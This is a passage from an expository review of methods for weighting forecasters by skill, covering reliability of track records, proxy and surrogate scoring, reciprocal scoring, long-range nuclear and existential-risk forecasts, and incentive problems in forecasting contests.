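Skill clearly lasted, but these correlations are low enough that luck could also explain much of the variation in scores. By the formula for split records, standardised scores from a full season have a reliability of about 0.53 for the volunteers in 2018 and 0.70 for the paid workers in 2019. An analyst should therefore discount a volunteer's lead over the average by nearly half, and a paid worker's by about a third. The paid workers' scores may be more reliable because they answered more questions, an average of 55 compared with the volunteers' 14.

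Himmelstein and colleagues then asked how soon a record becomes useful. They predicted accuracy on later questions from past performance, psychological tests and demographic details. Past performance was the best predictor once about 20 questions had resolved. In 2018, however, the most useful measure of past performance at that stage was how many forecasts people had made. Past accuracy became more informative than activity only after about 40 questions. Among the paid workers, who all had to forecast regularly, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

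The best models, both of which used item response theory, explained 57% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy in 2018, after 80 questions had resolved, and 53% in 2019, after 200. Models using the simple standardised scores explained 34% and 41%. These percentages are for differences in people's average accuracy, which are much easier to predict than the score of a single forecast. Himmelstein and colleagues also fitted the models to the same later forecasts they were used to explain, which makes the percentages higher than they would be if the models had to predict forecasts they hadn't been fitted to.

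A stricter test used questions that had played no part in the fitting. Skill estimates from item response theory correlated with accuracy on these new questions at 0.41 in 2018 and 0.55 in 2019, explaining 17% and 30% of the variation. Some of the unexplained variation is due to luck on the new questions, which no skill estimate could predict. The standardised scores did worse, at 0.28 and 0.48. The simpler adjustment for difficulty and timing did about as well as item response theory, at 0.36 and 0.55, and took seconds to compute instead of an hour or more.

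Better estimates of skill are useful for pooling if they improve the crowd's forecast. Himmelstein and colleagues ranked the forecasters by estimated skill and used the ranks as weights. The table gives the crowd's average score on new questions, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Basis for the weights | 2018 (64 questions) | 2019 (98 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Psychological tests and demographics only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
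| Standardised scores | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Adjusted for difficulty and timing | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Item response theory | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| Item response theory plus tests | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Every kind of weighting beat equal weights. In 2018 weighting improved daily accuracy by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions but lowered the crowd's Brier score by 7% to 13%. In 2019 it lowered the score by at most 5%. The finer measures of skill added little. In 2018 they beat the standardised scores by 0.06 or 0.07 standard deviations, and in 2019 the methods that used past accuracy did not differ significantly from one another.

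A measure can be better at picking out good forecasters without making the crowd's forecast more accurate, because small errors in the weights do little harm, as in the forecast combination puzzle. Himmelstein and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of weighting comes from having some valid way to tell skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

The statistical tests make the gains look more certain than they are. The 2018 tests counted each day's crowd forecast as a separate observation, which gave about 48,000 observations. But the crowd's forecast on a question usually changes little from one day to the next, and with only 64 questions, a few surprising outcomes could have changed the results considerably.

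### Shuffling the experts' answers

Panels in the classical model answer only ten or twenty seed questions, so luck could play a larger part in their scores than it would with hundreds. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke devised a test of whether luck could explain all the differences between experts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), they applied it to 49 studies with 526 experts.

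For each seed question, the test randomly assigns the panel's answers to a set of imaginary experts, one each. Each imaginary expert ends up with a mixture of real people's answers, so any lasting difference between the real experts disappears. The researchers scored the imaginary panel, repeated the shuffle 1,000 times, and looked at where the real panel's scores fell among the 1,000 results. If luck explained everything, the real panel would be like any other shuffle, as likely to fall in the top half as in the bottom half.

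Shuffling usually lowers a panel's average calibration score when the experts really differ. In the earlier example of two experts with ten seeds, the first had two surprises and scored 0.83, and the second had six and scored 0.0018, so their average was 0.42. If a shuffle gives each imaginary expert four surprises, split evenly between high and low, both score 0.10.

In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in most of the shuffles. In 20 studies it was higher than in 95% of them. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies, and the probability of it producing 20 or more is less than one in a trillion. The best expert's score was also higher than luck would predict, but there was stronger evidence that the worst expert's score was lower. A good score is easier to get by luck than a very bad one, which fits the earlier finding that excluding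 poor forecasters brings much of the benefit of weighting.

The result doesn't apply to every panel. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might be enough to explain the scores in about a fifth of the 49 studies. They get this figure by adding up the studies' p-values, which total 10.6, but a p-value is not the probability that luck explains the scores. When luck does explain a panel's scores, the p-value averages 0.5, so a total of 10.6 is compatible with as many as 21 such panels. Studies with more seed questions tended to show clearer differences.

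Even when experts really do differ in skill, equal weights can be better than performance weights. In the example of two experts whose errors had standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, equal weights were the better choice for anyone with fewer than about 29 past errors to go on. Cooke and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that anyone who thinks equal weights are at least as good as performance weights must believe that the experts' differences are due to chance, and that ruling out chance therefore refutes the case for equal weights.

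A consistent difference between experts can also have more than one cause. An expert who misunderstands how a lake's food web works may get ten questions about it wrong for the same reason, and the test will count this as a consistent difference between her and her colleagues. It will do the same if someone gives ten poor answers because he was tired all afternoon. A panel usually answers all its seed questions in one sitting, so the test can't distinguish a bad expert from a good one having a bad day. Giving the same experts a second set of seed questions some months later would help tell the two apart.

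## What can be done when the true outcome is unknown?

When a forecast's outcome is unknown, an analyst's options depend on why. The outcome may be a month away, like the result of a coming vote, or decades away, like the sea level in 2100. Sometimes nobody will ever observe it. Few scientists repeat other people's studies, so most forecasts about whether a finding would replicate never get an outcome. People may also dispute what happened, as when two governments disagree about whether a ceasefire held.

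Other forecasts depend on a condition that is never met, such as how many people would have died of COVID-19 if the government had ordered everyone to wear masks. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that such questions are tricky even when the condition is met. A forecaster may believe that masks save lives and still predict more deaths with an order than without one, because governments are more likely to order masks when an epidemic is bad. Karger and colleagues therefore ask for one forecast that assumes the government acts immediately and another that assumes it doesn't, although only one of these can ever have an outcome.

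### The bias in early answers

When outcomes are merely late, scoring only the questions that have already resolved can reverse the ranking of the forecasters. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen by the end of the year, and 40 of the events happen, ten in each quarter. One forecaster says 0.4 every time and another says 0.8. Before the year ends, the only resolved questions are those whose events have happened, so the forecaster who said 0.8 scores better, even though the one who said 0.4 scores better over all 100 questions.

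| Date | Questions resolved | Brier score of the forecaster who says 0.4 | Brier score of the forecaster who says 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 10, all yes | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| End of September | 30, all yes | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| After the deadline | 40 yes, 60 no | 0.24 | 0.40 |

An event can happen at any time during the year, but nobody can rule it out until the deadline passes. Every early answer is therefore a yes, which favours forecasters who give high probabilities. An analyst who started with equal weights and updated them by exponential weighting with η = ½ would give the worse forecaster 83% of the weight by the end of March and more than 99% by the end of September.

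The simplest remedy is to group questions by deadline and score none of them, even those that resolved early, until the deadline has passed. The analyst can also ask about shorter periods, such as whether each event will happen by the end of March, so that the yes and no answers arrive together.

### Scoring forecasts against the crowd

An analyst who can't wait for the outcome can score forecasts against a substitute. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) uses the crowd's estimate. If a forecaster says p and the crowd's estimate is m, her proxy score is (p − m)², and lower is better. If m is the event's true chance, her expected Brier score is (p − m)² + m(1 − m). The last term is the same for everyone, so proxy scores rank forecasters in the same order as their expected Brier scores.

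The proxy score still ranks forecasters correctly when the crowd is wrong on individual questions, as long as its estimates equal the true chance θ on average. Witkowski and colleagues call such estimates unbiased. If they have variance v around θ, the expected proxy score is (p − θ)² + v, and v is the same for every forecaster. The outcome is also unbiased, since it is 1 with probability θ, but it is so noisy that it takes about 340 outcomes to tell a forecaster who correctly says 0.7 from one who says 0.6. With unbiased crowd estimates whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take only about 16 questions.

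Bias is much more harmful than noise. In that example, the worse forecaster would score better if the crowd's estimates averaged less than 0.65, and adding questions would make this more certain. Suppose instead that the crowd says 0.8 when the true chance is 0.6. Adding m(1 − m) puts the proxy scores on the Brier scale, where they are 0.16 for a forecaster who says 0.8 and 0.20 for one who says 0.6. Their true expected scores are 0.28 and 0.24, so the proxy reverses the order.

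A plain average is usually too close to 0.5, so Witkowski and colleagues moved it further away with the usual recalibration formula and a = 2, which turns 0.7 into 0.84. They tested the method on first-week forecasts for 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters, they checked whether the one with the better proxy score also scored better against the real outcomes of 30 other questions.

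With 30 questions, proxy scores agreed with this check 65% of the time and outcome-based scores 71%. The check is unreliable because luck affects any set of 30 questions. After allowing for this, Witkowski and colleagues estimate that proxy scores identify the better forecaster 73% of the time and outcome-based scores 82%. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, presumably because they are less noisy. They fell behind as the number of questions grew, which suggests that the crowd's estimates were somewhat biased.

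Proxy scores can also come from the target questions themselves. When Witkowski and colleagues computed them on the same 30 questions that later decided the winner, agreement rose to 71%, as good as a record of 30 resolved questions. They suggest using such scores as weights but did not test this. In the example of the bill, A, B and C say 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and their average is 0.6. Weights inversely proportional to their proxy scores would raise the pooled forecast to 0.69 by giving B 85% of the weight, only because her forecast is nearest the average.

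These results come from a tournament that scored forecasters on real outcomes, so they had no reason to imitate one another. If their weights depended on closeness to the crowd, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.6 and expected the crowd to say 0.8 would get the most weight by reporting 0.8. Announcing proxy weights in advance may therefore make the forecasts less informative.

### Weighting people by how often they agree with others

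In 2019, Kurvers and colleagues proposed a simpler method that needs only yes/no answers. Each person's similarity score is the percentage of questions on which she agrees with another person, averaged over all the others. Forecasts above 50% count as yes and those below as no.

Suppose one person is right with probability a and the others are right with probability c, and their errors are independent. She then agrees with each of them with probability

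ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + a(2c − 1).

An expert's rate of agreement with the others rises with her accuracy if the others are right more than half the time, and falls if they are usually wrong. When the others are right 70% of the time, someone who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on 62% of questions, and someone who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. When the others are right only 40% of the time, the figures are 44% and 48%, so the less accurate person looks better.

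Atanasov and Himmelstein report rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 between similarity and accuracy in four data sets. Both were measured on the same questions, so the correlations don't show how well similarity predicts accuracy on new ones. The method also discards a lot of information, since forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as yes.

### Correcting for errors in other people's answers

Proxy scoring assumes that the crowd is unbiased. Surrogate scoring assumes that the available answers are sometimes wrong and corrects for how often. Suppose a judge rules on disputed outcomes. She says no to a fraction e₁ of the events that happened and yes to a fraction e₀ of those that didn't. If S₁ and S₀ are a forecast's Brier scores for a true yes and a true no, its surrogate score is

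[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the judge says yes, and

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if she says no.

Suppose a forecast is 0.7 and a judge is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the event happens. The surrogate score is −0.043 if the judge says yes and 0.623 if the judge says no. When the event happens, the judge says yes 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the same as the score based on the true outcome.

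The correction removes the bias but adds noise. Distinguishing the forecaster who says 0.7 from the one who says 0.6 would take about 1,050 rulings by this judge, compared with 340 true outcomes. If she were wrong 40% of the time, it would take about 9,900 rulings. The method is therefore most useful when the analyst has a fairly reliable judge and can measure the judge's error rates on cases where the truth later became clear.

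Usually there is no judge. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, replace her with the other forecasters. For each question they choose one of a forecaster's peers at random and turn that peer's forecast into a yes or no, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time. They work out the error rates from how often such answers agree. If a fraction q of the events happen, then:

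- one answer is yes with probability q(1 − e₁) + (1 − q)e₀;
- two peers' answers are both yes with probability q(1 − e₁)² + (1 − q)e₀²;
- three peers' answers are all yes with probability q(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − q)e₀³.

The analyst can estimate these three probabilities from the forecasts and solve for the three unknowns. If the probabilities are 38%, 26.2% and 20.5%, one solution is that 40% of the events happen and the error rates are e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1. But the equations have a second solution, in which 60% of the events happen and the error rates are 0.9 and 0.8. To rule out one of them, the analyst has to know whether more or less than half of the events happen.

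The method also assumes that each person's error rates are the same on every question, and that people's errors are independent given the outcome. Independence is hard to believe when everyone reads the same news. Suppose all the forecasters repeat one newspaper's yes-or-no predictions, which are wrong 30% of the time. The forecasters always agree, so the equations give error rates of zero, and the analyst ends up scoring everyone against the newspaper instead of the actual outcome.

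Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scores on 14 data sets, seven from forecasting tournaments and seven from student and laboratory groups. The correlation between surrogate and true scores was above 0.8 in nine of them. Of the people in the top 10% by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top 10% by true score, compared with the 10% expected by chance. When the team cut the data to four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell, and proxy scores had correlations above 0.8 with true scores in more data sets than surrogate scores did.

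Surrogate and true scores were measured on the same questions, and the tournament scores were mainly based on each person's last forecast. The majority was right on 86% to 96% of the tournament questions, so there were few shared errors that could distort the surrogate scores. The results are less reassuring about questions on which most people are wrong.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) treats proxy and surrogate scores as two ways to estimate the score a forecast would have received if the true outcome were known. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes weighting forecasts by their surrogate scores, so that those with better scores count for more in the pool.

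### Predicting another group's forecast

With proxy and surrogate scores, people state their beliefs and the analyst later compares those beliefs with the crowd's. Reciprocal scoring makes the comparison part of the task. Karger and colleagues recruit people with good track records, divide them into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and accurate should then look for the most accurate answer.

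A forecaster who is rewarded for matching other forecasters might guess what lazy people would say. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only her own answer.

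Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and believe that hard work leads everyone to the same number. The second condition is doubtful for a question like this, since careful researchers often reach very different answers.

The method also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. If a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few others understand, using it moves her forecast away from the other group's median. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make such private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if each person's chance is only 1%, they all miss it 61% of the time. Even if someone finds it, she has to persuade enough of her teammates to move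 the median.

In a randomised experiment, people using reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the experiment doesn't show how well one person's reciprocal score predicts her later accuracy, which an analyst needs to know to set weights.

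In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues consider sound even in hindsight. Their convergence is weak evidence that the ranking is accurate, because the method rewards people for agreeing.

### Signs of skill that need no outcomes

Some signs of skill come from how people forecast, or from tests they take beforehand. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of these signs using 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured forecasting behaviour on one half and correlated it with accuracy on the other. Tests and questionnaires needed no such split. Positive correlations mean that people with the trait were more accurate.

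| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy, for comparison | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd (proxy score) | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Making smaller changes when updating | 0.45 |
| Updating more often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning and numeracy | 0.27 |
| More extreme first forecasts | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 |
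| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |

Past accuracy is the best guide, but proxy scores come close, even when they use only the first forecast on each question. In another study that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, 175 people forecast 11 events. Proxy scores correlated with accuracy at 0.66 on the same questions and 0.44 on different ones. They were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones.

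Atanasov and Himmelstein also combined the signs in a statistical model that drops any that add too little. When the model used no outcomes, closeness to the crowd counted most, followed by extremity. The best forecasters tended to lean the same way as the crowd but gave more extreme probabilities. This may only mean that the crowd's estimate was too cautious, and Atanasov and Himmelstein note that extremity might have added nothing if they had moved that estimate further from 0.5. Frequent updating also helped, and the reasoning tests added a little. The model dropped political knowledge, open-mindedness, degrees and self-rated expertise.

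Coherence is another sign of skill, and it is mathematically linked to accuracy. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. Subtracting 0.067 from each gives the closest coherent forecast. Whoever wins, that forecast's total squared error will be 0.013 lower than hers, so an analyst can know before the election that she is making an avoidable error.

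Coherent forecasters seem to be more skilled, though coherence doesn't guarantee knowledge, since anyone can give each of three candidates a one-third chance. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a test of coherent reasoning whose scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.50 in the 18-question version and 0.39 in the 9-question version. Those figures come from a different group of people and questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

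An analyst can use reasoning and coherence tests before anyone has made a forecast, so they are useful for choosing a panel. Forecasters' updating takes longer to observe and is easy to fake. If forecasters got more weight for making frequent small changes, they could move every forecast by one point a day without learning anything.

### When the crowd is wrong

Suppose 99 people give an event a 10% chance and one person gives it 90%. Any score based only on their forecasts is the same whether or not the event happens, so it can't be used to tell whether the crowd is right or shares a mistake. Proxy and similarity scores give the dissenter a low weight even if that person is the only one who has understood the situation.

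Measures based on agreement do the opposite of contribution weighting, which gives forecasters a bonus for differing from the others when outcomes show that the difference helped. Without outcomes, an analyst can't tell useful disagreement from error. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore suggest that agreement measures may be most helpful for finding a small group whose average is about as accurate as the whole crowd's. That would save money on a long project, but it wouldn't correct the crowd's mistakes.

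Asking people an extra question can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. With the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and also predict what others will say. The analyst then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but on average they expect 75% to say yes. "No" is more popular than predicted, at 35% instead of 25%, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works here because the people who know the right answer also know that many others will get it wrong. It can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

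If the answers to similar questions are known, the analyst can first check the crowd's forecasts against them. If events to which the crowd gives an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time, she can replace 80% with 60% before computing proxy scores, and the forecaster who said 60% will then rank first. She can also use these questions to check whether a forecaster who disagrees with everyone else tends to be right.

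## Does a record carry over to other subjects, longer horizons and changed conditions?

A forecaster can have real skill on past questions and still be no better than anyone else on the next one. The next question may be about a different subject or a more distant future. The world may have changed since she earned her record, or she may start forecasting differently once her forecasts are weighted by her record.

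### A different subject

The earlier estimate of skill shrank a forecaster's score x towards the group mean m in proportion to its reliability r. If skill on the past questions has a correlation of c with skill on the target questions, and skill varies equally on both, the estimate for the targets becomes

m + c × r(x − m).

Suppose the average Brier score is 0.20, a forecaster has scored 0.14, and the reliability is 0.5. We should then attribute half of her 0.06 lead to luck and expect her to score 0.17 on more questions of the same kind. If c is 0.5, only half of the remaining lead carries over to equally hard questions on another subject, so her expected score there is 0.185.

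Users of the classical model try to keep c high by matching the seed questions to the targets. The ideal seeds are often unavailable, so analysts usually settle for existing data on the same subject or forthcoming data on a neighbouring one, according to Hanea and Nane. "The same subject" is a narrow category. If the target questions are about *Salmonella* infections in particular Dutch provinces, a confidential report on past outbreaks there can supply same-subject seeds. If the target is the national total, Hanea and Nane suggest treating the provincial figures as a neighbouring subject. Sometimes only neighbouring subjects are available. One panel had to judge the effects of a parasite on a recently infected oyster species, so the seeds covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

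Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate to neighbouring fields. For projects that span several disciplines, they suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions.

Even on the same subject, skill at one task may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared how well experts estimated single quantities with how well they judged the dependence between quantities. Experts who did better at one task tended to do worse at the other, so weights based on the first would have favoured the wrong people for the second. Seed questions should therefore require the same form of answer as the target questions.

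In forecasting tournaments, accuracy carried over from one type of question to another, but the questions were all short-range and about world politics, and forecasters could research them. A test of what people already know may be a poorer guide to how well they forecast. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2018–2019, forecasters took a true-or-false quiz on political knowledge and rated their confidence in each answer. Overconfidence on the quiz did not consistently predict forecasting accuracy. This was a weak test of Cooke's approach, because the quiz was an unreliable measure even of political knowledge, especially after the organisers cut it from 50 questions to 15 for the second season.

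### A longer horizon

Long-range track records are rare. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making foundation, points out that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to score and that the information needed to check the precise ones may be unavailable.

Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts once the 25 years were up, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 (lower is better), but no better on borders (0.097 and 0.092).

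A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well the forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | 5-year forecasts | 25-year forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

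The specialists' lead on proliferation lasted for 25 years and grew. Tetlock and his co-authors favor the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that are not obvious to outsiders. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

The evidence is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests. Only three of the countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Specialists gave them average 25-year chances of 71% to 75%, and generalists 51% to 54%. There were only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. They also counted as specialists because of their careers, not their past accuracy, so the study doesn't show directly that people with good five-year records make good 25-year forecasts.

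The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better record so far. But weighting the two groups by this record would barely change the longer-term forecasts, because the groups nearly agree on them. Any weighting of their averages gives a 100-year risk between 40% and 42%.

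The specialists' forecasts are more consistent across time horizons. A constant risk of 5% per decade compounds to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over a century, which matches the specialists' forecast. A risk of 13% per decade would compound to 75%, far above the others' forecast of 42%. This is only suggestive, since averages needn't compound as one person's forecasts should.

A quiet period also provides little evidence about who forecasts a rare event well. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 0.2% a year and another at 1%, or 18% and 63% over a century. If an analyst starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' theorem, 25 years of peace raise the first forecaster's weight only to 55%. A war in the next year would cut it to 20%. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the proliferation specialists would have scored worse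 than everyone else, at 0.85 against 0.73. They recommend the logarithmic score for such questions. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get almost the same Brier score (0.998 and 0.980), but the 0.1% forecast gets a much worse logarithmic score (6.9 against 4.6).

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test whether short-run accuracy could help settle disagreements about the distant future. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, all either experts on particular threats or superforecasters. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about disasters by 2100. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe of any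 kind, the medians were 20% and 9%.

By 2025, 38 of the short-run questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of long-run risk.

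This has a direct consequence for weighting. With N forecasters whose average is p̄, the weighted pool is

p̄ + Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)(pᵢ − p̄).

If the weights are uncorrelated with the forecasts, the second term is zero and the pool equals the plain average. In this tournament, weighting people by short-run accuracy would therefore have had little effect on the group's estimate of long-run risk.

The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant. With 38 questions, luck would make any real correlation look weaker. If half the variation in the accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. Many of the questions were about things that rarely happen or change slowly. Individual forecasters did worse on them than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Such questions may not have tested the skills that matter for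 judging unprecedented dangers.

Groups with equal overall scores can also differ in accuracy from subject to subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts had given it a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

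An analyst interested in AI risk might count only the AI questions, which would favour the experts. But all four results went the same way, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They also show who expected rapid progress, which is different from knowing whether rapid progress leads to disaster.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Short-run records are therefore less useful for choosing between them and less worried forecasters, because outcomes can show who is more accurate only on questions where their forecasts differ.

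In a later Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Every ten percentage points of weight that an analyst moves from the sceptics to the concerned group adds about two percentage points to the pooled estimate. Because the groups disagreed so widely, the participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

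For example, one question in the original tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. An analyst who started with equal weights and applied Bayes' theorem would give the experts 90% of the weight if he does and 48% if he doesn't. A single surprise would count for far more than many expected results. The analyst would still have to argue that being right about this question makes someone a better judge of catastrophe.

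### When the world changes

Suppose that every quarter an analyst asks two forecasters for the probability that house prices will rise. One relies on the trend and always says 95%, while the other worries about a crash and always says 70%. Prices rise for 40 quarters and then start to fall. With exponential weights and η = ½, the trend-follower has 85% of the weight just before the first fall, more than at any earlier time. The pooled forecast for that quarter is 91%, and its Brier score is 0.83. With equal weights, the forecast would have been 82.5% and the score 0.68.

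The high weight was reasonable while the trend lasted, and the analyst could not have predicted from the record that the trend would end. But old successes still count toward the weight after they stop being relevant, so the trend-follower loses the lead only after nine falls in a row.

One remedy is a rolling window, which uses only the most recent outcomes. Another is discounting, which reduces the influence of every old score each quarter. In the table, the window covers eight quarters and the discount is 10% per quarter.

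| Scores used | Trend-follower's weight before the first fall | Falls until she loses the lead | Equivalent number of past questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 85% | 9 | 40 |
| Last eight quarters | 59% | 2 | 8 |
| All, discounted | 61% | 2 | about 18 |

Reacting faster leaves the analyst with less information, as the last column shows. Forty quarters of discounted scores contain about as much information as 18 equally weighted scores. In the earlier example of two experts with similar accuracy, the analyst needed about 29 past errors to match equal weighting. A window of eight or 16 quarters never supplies that many, however long the experts keep forecasting. The analyst could raise the learning rate to make more use of the few remaining scores, but luck would then also move the weights more. The fixed-share rule, which keeps some weight on everyone, involves a similar trade-off.

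Windows and discounting rely on the recent past being the best guide, but an older period may be more relevant if its conditions return. In a study of six exchange-traded funds, described in a New Economics Papers (2026) abstract, the best forecaster depended on market conditions. Choosing forecasters by current conditions rather than by recent performance reduced losses in volatile periods by about 24%. The abstract gives no comparable figure for calm periods, when the advantage may have been smaller.

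Oelrich and colleagues apply this idea to pooling by weighting experts according to their past accuracy under similar conditions. The analyst chooses variables that might affect the experts' accuracy, such as inflation or unemployment, and averages each expert's logarithmic scores from past periods when those variables were close to their current values. In one version, the weights also depend on the number of such periods. If one of two experts scored better by an average of 0.1 per question, she gets 55% of the weight when there are two similar periods and 88% when there are 20.

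It is hard to decide how similar past conditions must be to count. A strict definition makes the evidence more relevant but leaves less of it. A record of 100 quarters might include 12 in recession, of which perhaps only one or two also had high inflation. Matching on more variables soon leaves no forecasts to average. Local weights also can't identify the best expert in a crisis unlike any before it. Equal weights are then a sensible default, and they would have softened the first shock in the housing example.

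### When forecasters respond to the weights

Brier scores reward honest forecasts, but a prize for the best Brier score may not. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 70% chance, and whoever scores best wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If the other nine say 70%, the tenth has these options:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 10% |
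| 80% | 0.22 | 70% |
| 60% | 0.22 | 30% |

The honest forecast has the best expected score but by far the lowest chance of winning. Even shifting the forecast in the less likely direction triples her chances, because she no longer has to share the prize.

More questions don't solve the problem if the answers are related. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of forecasting politics before an election that two parties are equally likely to win. Suppose there are 20 questions, and each event has an 80% chance if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does. A calibrated forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on the first party says 80% every time. Her expected score is 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses, for an average of 0.34. She is a worse forecaster, but she beats all her calibrated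 rivals nearly half the time, so an analyst who gives most of the weight to the forecaster with the best score will often give it to a gambler.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proves that no contest that picks one winner by a fixed rule can always make honest reporting strictly better than any alternative. Suppose everyone else forecasts 50% on each of m yes/no questions. There are 2ᵐ possible sets of answers, and each report the remaining forecaster could make wins for some of these sets and loses for the others. Because there are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many ways to divide the sets into wins and losses, two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of them therefore loses nothing by submitting the other.

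The simplest remedy is to pay each forecaster according to her own score and ignore her rank. If there can be only one prize, a lottery works. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

1/n + (average Brier score of the others − her own)/n.

Her chance of winning now falls linearly as her score gets worse, so she does best by reporting what she believes. In the example, she wins 10% of the time if she says 70% and 9.9% if she says 80%. But skill also makes little difference, since someone whose score is better than the others' average by 0.1 wins only 11% of the time. With many independent questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which favours skilled people much more strongly.

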